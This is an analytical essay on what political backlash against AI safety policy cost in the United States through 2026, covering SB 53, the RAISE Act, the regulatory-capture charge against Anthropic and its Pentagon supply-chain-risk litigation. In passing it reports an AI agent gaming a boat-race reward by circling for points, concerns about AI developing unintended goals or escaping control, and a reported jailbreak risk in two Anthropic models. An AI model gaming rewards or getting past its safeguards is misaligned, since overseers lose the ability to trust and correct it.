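# What backlash against AI safety costs besides repealed rules

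## What backlash can cost besides repealed rules

In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new director of the US government's AI testing center four days after he started, because of his ties to the AI company Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, which draws on reporting by The Hill. His removal didn't change any law or cause any rule to lapse.

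AI safety policy consists of the laws, government offices and voluntary commitments meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping their developers' control. In the United States, technology companies have organized against it, and since 2025 the federal government has opposed it too. This opposition has overturned few laws, but it has caused other losses, including the loss of the director.

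Political scientists call this sort of opposition "backlash", but they differ over how much the word should cover. In everyday American speech it means a conservative reaction to progressive change. In *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, Mansbridge and Shames (2008) instead defined it in terms of power, as resistance to a challenge to the status quo, whatever the ideology of either side. They also suggested limiting the word to acts of coercive power, which excludes genuine persuasion. On that definition, a legislator who drops a safety bill because a donor threatens to fund a rival has experienced backlash, but one who drops it because the case against it persuaded them has not.

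*Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023) argues that laws provoke their own opponents by imposing losses, overreaching, or challenging arrangements that people value. On the podcast Trending Globally, Patashnik called backlash "a sharp adverse reaction in politics", the kind that follows when a change meant to win support sets off widely noticed resistance among organized groups, voters or the public. This definition doesn't require coercion, so resistance through honest persuasion counts too.

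The broader reading is more practical for AI because the same opponents often argue, lobby and threaten in the same month. Counter-mobilization therefore means organized action by opponents in response to a policy or to a movement's success. A backlash cost is a loss that counter-mobilization causes to a movement, its allies or its future options, other than the repeal or weakening of an existing rule. This definition excludes ordinary, visible policy defeats such as the end of a 1970s federal rule that required new American cars not to start until their occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated the rule, and Congress ended it.

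The definition applies regardless of who was right. If advocates exaggerate a danger and lose credibility when their opponents organize to point this out, that loss is a backlash cost, even though the public may be better off for it.

### The policies that drew opposition

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the government. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and later that year his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Straight Arrow News'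 *Third AI leader out in a year* describes as a shift toward "innovation" over "safety". Newsom signed a new California bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Hengesbaugh, Cole and colleagues recount in *California Law Opens American Frontier in AI Model Regulation*. It makes large developers publish a safety framework, creates a channel for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Eight days later Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. She signed the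 final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Those state laws still stand, and by October 2026 Illinois had enacted one too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In November New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The same month, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) described a proposed successor that would add independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies use.

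New York's amendments are a borderline case because legislatures routinely bargain over bills. Technology companies pressed hard, and the governor softened what legislators had proposed, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The dropped provisions had never bound anyone, so losing them counts as an effect of backlash other than repeal.

### The kinds of cost

Setting repeal aside leaves seven kinds of loss: reputation, access, staff, research labels, legal expense, blocked future rules and lost messengers.

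Officials are less likely to listen to a movement with a bad reputation. Opponents of AI safety rules have attacked the movement's reputation in two main ways. They charge that the rules amount to regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the firms it covers, for example by burdening their smaller rivals. They also associate AI safety with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and a large source of money and staff for AI safety work. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the Trump administration's attacks on EA as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". If so, the philosophy is a secondary target. The attacks also hurt the reputations of people who receive EA funding, including those who have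 never cared for the philosophy.

Backlash can also make people and organizations lose access, meaning contracts, meetings, data, and invitations to advise. A company can lose federal customers, for example, or an expert can lose a seat on a panel. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations, such as METR, that test AI models or a developer's safeguards. They are unusually vulnerable because they can do little until someone gives them access.

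Backlash can also lead directors to leave and discourage candidates from applying. Even after the vacancy is filled, the new hire may need a year to learn what the predecessor knew.

Changing a research label is sometimes trivial, since a laboratory can remove "safety" from its grant applications and run the same experiments. The loss is real when researchers change their work to fit the new label or drop a topic altogether. Dropping a topic for fear of the consequences is an example of a chilling effect, in which fear leads people to give up lawful speech, research or advocacy. This is the hardest of these losses to document because there is no record of the grant applications that researchers decided not to write.

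Legal disputes are expensive even for the side that wins. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena has to hire lawyers, search its email and take staff off other work, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Blocked future rules mostly come through preemption, the overriding of a lower government's law by a higher government's. The effect depends on whether the higher law is a "ceiling", which forbids stricter lower-level rules, or a "floor", which allows them. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, according to Davis Polk. If Congress adopted 15 days nationally, New York's 72-hour rule would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. Losing that rule would be ordinary repeal by another route. If Congress extended the ceiling to everything it had left unregulated, New York also couldn't require independent audits,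 which it has not yet done, and only this second effect blocks future rules. An executive order is weaker because it can direct government lawyers to sue but cannot determine how judges rule. Even so, the prospect of a suit may make a cautious legislature hesitate, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned clients that the RAISE Act could face one.

A messenger is a person or group whose identity makes a message credible to a particular audience. A Republican legislator who tells Republicans that AI needs safety rules reaches people who would ignore the same words from a Democrat or a San Francisco nonprofit. Opponents can make this role politically risky, for example through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A super PAC needs to punish only one or two legislators for the rest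 to notice.

One event can fall under several of these headings, so adding them up would count some harms more than once. When an official loses a job because of a former employer, for example, the agency loses staff, the employer may lose standing with the agency, and other people who have worked for that employer learn that their own job prospects may be worse.

### Two problems of inference

A loss that follows a campaign against AI safety may have had another cause. New administrations routinely replace officials and rename offices, budgets shrink for reasons unrelated to the agency, and powerful people quarrel. To judge whether backlash caused a loss, we have to ask what would have happened with the same government, budget and personalities if nobody had organized against AI safety.

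It is hard to tell how far backlash against AI safety explains the dismissal of CAISI director Collin Burns in April 2026. The White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In the Commerce Department's version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. The Post's account is more specific, and The Hill's is similar. But even if the Post's account is entirely correct, the administration was by then quarrelling with Anthropic in particular, and hostility to one company is different from opposition to AI safety. Both probably played a part, but the public accounts don't establish how much each contributed.

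A decision-maker's own statement of the reason for a decision is strong evidence, especially in a document from the time. Comparison also helps. If a new government strips one AI safety office but spares a similar one, the change of government cannot be the whole explanation. The fact that a loss followed backlash is weak evidence that backlash caused it, and so is a low number on its own. The testing center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but that gap is a cost of backlash only if the center would have received more without its opponents.

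However, a standard of proof high enough to exclude every coincidence will also exclude some real losses, especially chilling effects. Officials who retaliate seldom put it in writing, and people who keep quiet out of fear seldom say so.

The other problem is that most disputes over AI have not ended as of December 2026. Persistence is how long a loss from backlash continues after the policy dispute that caused it ends, so nobody can measure it yet in those cases. We can measure only how long a loss has lasted so far, which is the minimum it will last in total. Statisticians call such data right-censored. If a drug trial stops after two years, a patient who is still alive has survived for at least two years, and an analyst who recorded exactly two years would make the drug look worse than it is. Similarly, an office whose head left in July and had not been replaced by November had gone at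 least four months without one, but the vacancy could end a week later or last until the next president.

Older fights over guns, tobacco and climate science have run long enough to show more of how the effects of backlash change over time. But they are a skewed sample. People still write about them partly because the damage lasted, and few historians study campaigns whose effects faded within a year.

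### Why duration matters

How long a loss lasts can matter more than how bad it is at the start, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Take a loss that begins at a rate of C units a month and halves every h months. After t months the rate is C × 2^(−t/h). Adding up that rate over all future time gives

total loss = C × h / 0.693,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A sharp loss of 10 units a month with a half-life of one month therefore comes to about 14 units in all. A mild loss of 2 units a month that stays steady for ten years comes to 2 × 120, or 240. The mild loss starts at a fifth of the rate and ends up nearly 17 times as large. The units are illustrative, since no common scale exists for lost staff, lost reputation and laws that never passed.

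An early observer would rank the two the wrong way round:

| Months since the start | Sharp loss, total so far | Steady loss, total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6 | 6 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 12 |
| 12 | 14.4 | 24 |
| 120 | 14.4 | 240 |

The steady loss overtakes the sharp one only in the eighth month. Several of the AI disputes are younger than that.

Real losses are less smooth than either pattern. A vacancy ends the day someone takes the job, a preemption statute keeps its full force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and a reputation may recover and then fall again at the next hostile hearing. The sum also gives every month the same weight, which is debatable because AI changes so fast. A year without a working testing center may do more harm in 2026 than in 2034. If so, the sharp early loss deserves more weight, but it would equal the steady loss in this example only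 if the importance of a month halved every four months.

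## The charge that Anthropic wants regulation to shut out rivals

The charge of regulatory capture is one of the oldest attacks on AI safety policy. In the best-known case, in October 2025, a White House adviser made it against Anthropic, which had supported California's SB 53.

### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) likens humanity to a child who switches on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems develop goals their makers didn't intend and partly because they had begun to help build their successors. He made the comparatively mild request that the public force AI companies to share data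 on jobs, monitor harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His claim about the effects of state laws is much easier to check than his claim about Anthropic's motives.

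Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks didn't address the point about safety and instead called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, by which point the argument was more about Anthropic's political allegiance than about startups.

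Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the concern about startups on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This last argument only partly answers the charge, because a company could court startups that build products on its model while trying to keep out competing startups that train their own.

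### The 2023 dispute over licenses

Critics had made much the same accusation two years earlier, over a stronger proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licenses of developers that broke the rules. He said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. IBM's witness at the same hearing argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead.

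A licensing requirement is a barrier to entry because a company that can't get a license can't compete. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had particular reason to worry, because they can't control what strangers do with a downloaded model, and an agency that held them responsible for its use might never license them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta published its models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome too. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open source.

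Congress never passed a licensing law, and the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 53 later used the same threshold and also did not require licenses, so Sacks was criticizing a disclosure law with an argument that critics had developed against licensing.

### What capture theory predicts

The argument has a respectable source in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms gain a lot from a favorable rule, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that hardly anybody finds it worth fighting. He thought an industry would want subsidies, control over new entrants, restraints on substitutes and help in fixing prices. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had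 not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers used many of them, and where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

For AI, the theory predicts that the companies asking for a rule will bear less of its cost, relative to their size, than their rivals. This usually happens because some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, so it would pay about 0.07% of revenue, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would pay 10%. But if the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, no company would pay more than 1%.

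### SB 53 as a test

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Developer | Main duties | Civil penalty |
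|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue | None | None |
| Model above 10^26 operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short factual report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | None |
| Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments, and give staff an anonymous channel for concerns | Up to $1 million per violation |

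Amodei's word "exempt" is therefore slightly too strong. A small company that trains a very large model still has light duties. The short report covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most developers announce anyway. Few small companies will reach even that tier soon. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 paired the same computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million.

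Estimates of how many companies the law covers differ, but all are small. The think tank Brookings estimated roughly five to eight, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also said that no existing model came near the computing threshold, which contradicts its estimate, because under the statute a company's revenue matters only after the company has crossed that threshold. The United States Studies Centre in Australia counted three models above the threshold, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. On either count, the startups that Sacks said he was defending were outside the law's main provisions.

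The bill's history also fits the theory poorly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits that would have been required from 2030. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These groups represent large technology companies, among others, so their opposition suggests they did not think SB 53 protected large AI developers as a class, although the committee warned that some of them might not have caught up with the latest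 amendments.

A narrower charge, that the law burdens Anthropic less than its rivals, survives this test better. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Anthropic had published a framework in 2023, so requiring everyone to do the same adds little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of its less careful competitors. But those competitors include Google and Meta, which are far richer than Anthropic, and a penalty of at most $1 million per violation won't drive either out of the market.

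### Motives, money and an angry government

The best argument for the charge is that the rules could expand later. Once a state has a reporting system and specialists to run it, legislators can lower the thresholds or bring back the audits, and the companies that helped from the beginning will know the system best. SB 53 leaves room for this. Its findings say that smaller companies' models may need additional legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers will also cross the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The revenue test would still protect them from the heavier duties unless legislators removed it.

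Anthropic has also spent money to influence the 2026 elections. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) considers this spending together with the company's filing to sell shares to the public, and points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the much weaker SB 53. "Opposed" is a simplification, because Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024 and, after legislators had made many of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Even so, the record fits a company that prefers rules it can easily comply with better than one that wants to shut out rivals, since SB 1047 would have been harder for rivals to meet than SB 53.

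Clark was warning about AI before Anthropic was founded in 2021, which counts against the charge of fear-mongering, the claim that the company invented the danger to get the rule. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a warning about a program that was supposed to win a boat race. It had instead learned to drive in circles collecting points, setting the boat on fire and never finishing. Clark's sincerity doesn't settle the matter, since people can honestly believe in a rule that also makes them money.

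The other main evidence in the company's defense is its conflict with Washington, which a company trying to capture its regulator would normally avoid. Amodei missed a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, and the company refused requests to use its models for domestic surveillance, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. At the time, it had a two-year, $200 million defense agreement to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted the company in February 2026.

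However, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had already given a good reply in October 2025, when he accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the entire country, as Nolan reports. The blacklisting shows that Anthropic hadn't captured the Trump administration, but the company could still have been trying to shape the law in Sacramento, where it had more friends. The strongest evidence against the charge is that SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and companies of its size or larger.

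An experiment could test whether the accusation makes people less willing to support safety rules by showing it to half of a random sample, showing the other half something neutral, and asking everyone about the same bill. Legislation is cruder evidence, but it shows little sign of a large effect. Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Sacks wrote his post, so the post could not have stopped it, but New York and Illinois enacted their own frontier laws afterwards. Democrats lead both states, however, and the charge may have had more effect on Republicans, who were more likely to trust Sacks.

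### The charge in 2026

Sacks raised the subject again in July 2026, this time over models that anyone can download. Some critics said that Chinese developers had built such models with stolen intellectual property. Sacks answered on the All-In podcast that treating the models as tainted would cripple American open-source development. He also said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", as quoted in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). That month 25 companies, not including Anthropic, signed a letter supporting open models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*.

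In September Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together, with outside evaluators checking that they did. He wanted the government to help because competitors who agree on how fast to move may break antitrust law. Sacks, the former AI czar, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". He wrote that insisting on their own regulatory framework was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson quoted him in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) and added the argument about fixed costs, that startups can't absorb the price of an audit as a large company can. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written nearly all of the column, so it is better evidence of how easily the charge is repeated than of whether it is true.

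Sacks wanted AI developers to face product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause, instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability avoids the problem of fixed costs, because a company whose products do no harm pays little. But it works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times what it is worth.

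By the autumn, people who favor regulation were voicing similar suspicions. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Writers on the left have distrusted large technology companies for years, and a request by competitors to coordinate would have worried them even if Sacks had never made his accusation. Their criticism therefore doesn't prove that the accusation had spread across the political spectrum.

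In the October dispute over a leaked draft of a federal bill, the loudest complaints were that the bill was too weak, not that it would shut out Anthropic's rivals. The draft's 37 pages never mention Anthropic, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. But the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and would have outside evaluators grade the most powerful models every 180 days. Both features sound like what Sacks had warned about, but the draft also has a $500 million revenue test.

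Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a dangerous model, and that the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. One lawyer whom Hashim quotes expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Audits like that wouldn't keep many startups out of the market. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. This is also an accusation of capture in the broad sense, but Hashim expects weak rules and Sacks expects burdensome ones, so they can't both be right about what Anthropic wants from the same provision.

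Anthropic "found itself on the defensive", according to Semafor's report on the leak, and Cimino promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state law. Anthropic lost standing among safety advocates, but they had read the bill and wanted a stronger one, so the loss wasn't simply a cost of backlash against AI safety. The backlash may have contributed indirectly. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. If so, the administration's hostility has led one of the few large companies that lobby for safety rules to ask for weaker ones. Cimino gives a more ordinary explanation, that the draft put ideas Anthropic had been promoting for months into legal language and took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. Companies also tend to prefer light enforcement even when the White House isn't hostile to them.

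LeCun made the accusation against Amodei in 2023, and Sacks was still making it almost a year after SB 53 became law. But each time critics revived it, they were responding to something new that Anthropic had proposed or declined to sign, so its persistence is better evidence that they keep using the argument than that it has lastingly harmed Anthropic. If the company's reputation in Congress had suffered badly, offices there would probably avoid its advice. But Cimino, admittedly the company's own lobbyist, says policymakers wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in the form of a bill.

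## Anthropic's loss of federal business and access

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had lost the Defense Department as a customer, though congressional offices were still talking to the company. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, dropped Anthropic's model Claude after the two sides failed to agree on what the military could do with it. The government also tried to cut Anthropic off from every other federal agency and from military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that ruling, Judge Rita Lin sided mostly with Anthropic but relied largely on facts that neither side disputed.

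### The contract terms

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025. Its usage policy was looser for the military than for the public, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human making the decision. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

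In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans.

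Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and declare the company a supply-chain risk. Or he might treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions.

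Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

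### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, Section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to prevent an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting them. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also lets officials exclude risky suppliers, but a company challenging such a decision goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

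Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. Winning only one would leave the other designation in effect.

The department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had become a greater risk during the negotiations, partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

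The government largely didn't answer Anthropic's evidence about the technology. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the model doesn't change and Anthropic can't access it. The department and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it for operations. The government eventually stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

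A better argument for the government is that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this argument in the only outside brief filed on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. This risk is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, but a poor one for the government's personnel office to block Claude, as it did within hours of Trump's order.

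### What the courts decided

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. Her order, Lin (2026), left the department free to switch to another AI company and took effect after seven days. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

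In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects, denied it a fair chance to respond, and violated section 3252. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken only preliminary steps against Anthropic. In early September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because Lin's ruling didn't cover the 2018 law.

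The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had hinted at their reasoning in May by suggesting that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. Unpredictability alone wouldn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, so this argument depends mainly on distrust.

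The two courts applied different statutes, so one designation could fall while the other survived. But they also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found illegal retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because the circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the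 2018 law stays in force until a court or the department removes it.

### The export controls of June 2026

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic again. In April the company announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials on it. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. Around the same time, according to news reports Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos.

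This improvement was interrupted in June. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a Thursday to say that users might be able to jailbreak Mythos and another powerful Anthropic model, Fable. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards. On Friday night the government imposed strict export controls, which limit foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic then took both models offline for everyone, possibly because it is hard to identify which users of an online service are foreign nationals.

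Administration officials said that Anthropic had released the technology despite knowing a jailbreak was possible, and that it had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue". A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos.

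Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A person close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and said it had cut off the foreign organization, a telecommunications company, without needing a threat. Most of the people Axios quoted were anonymous, and they disagree on whether Anthropic refused to act, which is the main fact needed to judge the government's response.

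The shutdown was short. Anthropic and the administration reached an agreement that same month allowing the company to release both models, according to TechSpot, but the agreement did not settle the lawsuit over the blacklist.

This episode is a doubtful example of backlash against AI safety. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, complained that the models' safeguards were too weak. Many safety advocates want governments to be able to restrict a dangerous model, although they would probably have preferred a slower, more orderly procedure. The earlier Pentagon dispute may still have made officials less patient. One told Axios that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor and that those who had argued for giving it a chance were now having doubts. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

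### What Anthropic lost and recovered

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this estimate assuming a boycott that Lin's order suspended after about five weeks.

The documented losses are smaller. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

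The military business was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $7 billion in October 2025. It is unclear whether the department formally canceled its contracts. Clearinghouse reports that it canceled them after the designation, but the government argued to Lin that it hadn't yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Either way, the department was phasing out Claude. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer said the department planned to finish by 30 September. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

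| Loss | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | 27 February | Lin's order suspended it after 34 days; she ruled it unlawful in August |
| Ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | 27 February | Lin's order suspended it after 34 days; she struck it down in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | 3 March | Lin's order suspended it after 30 days; she struck it down in August |
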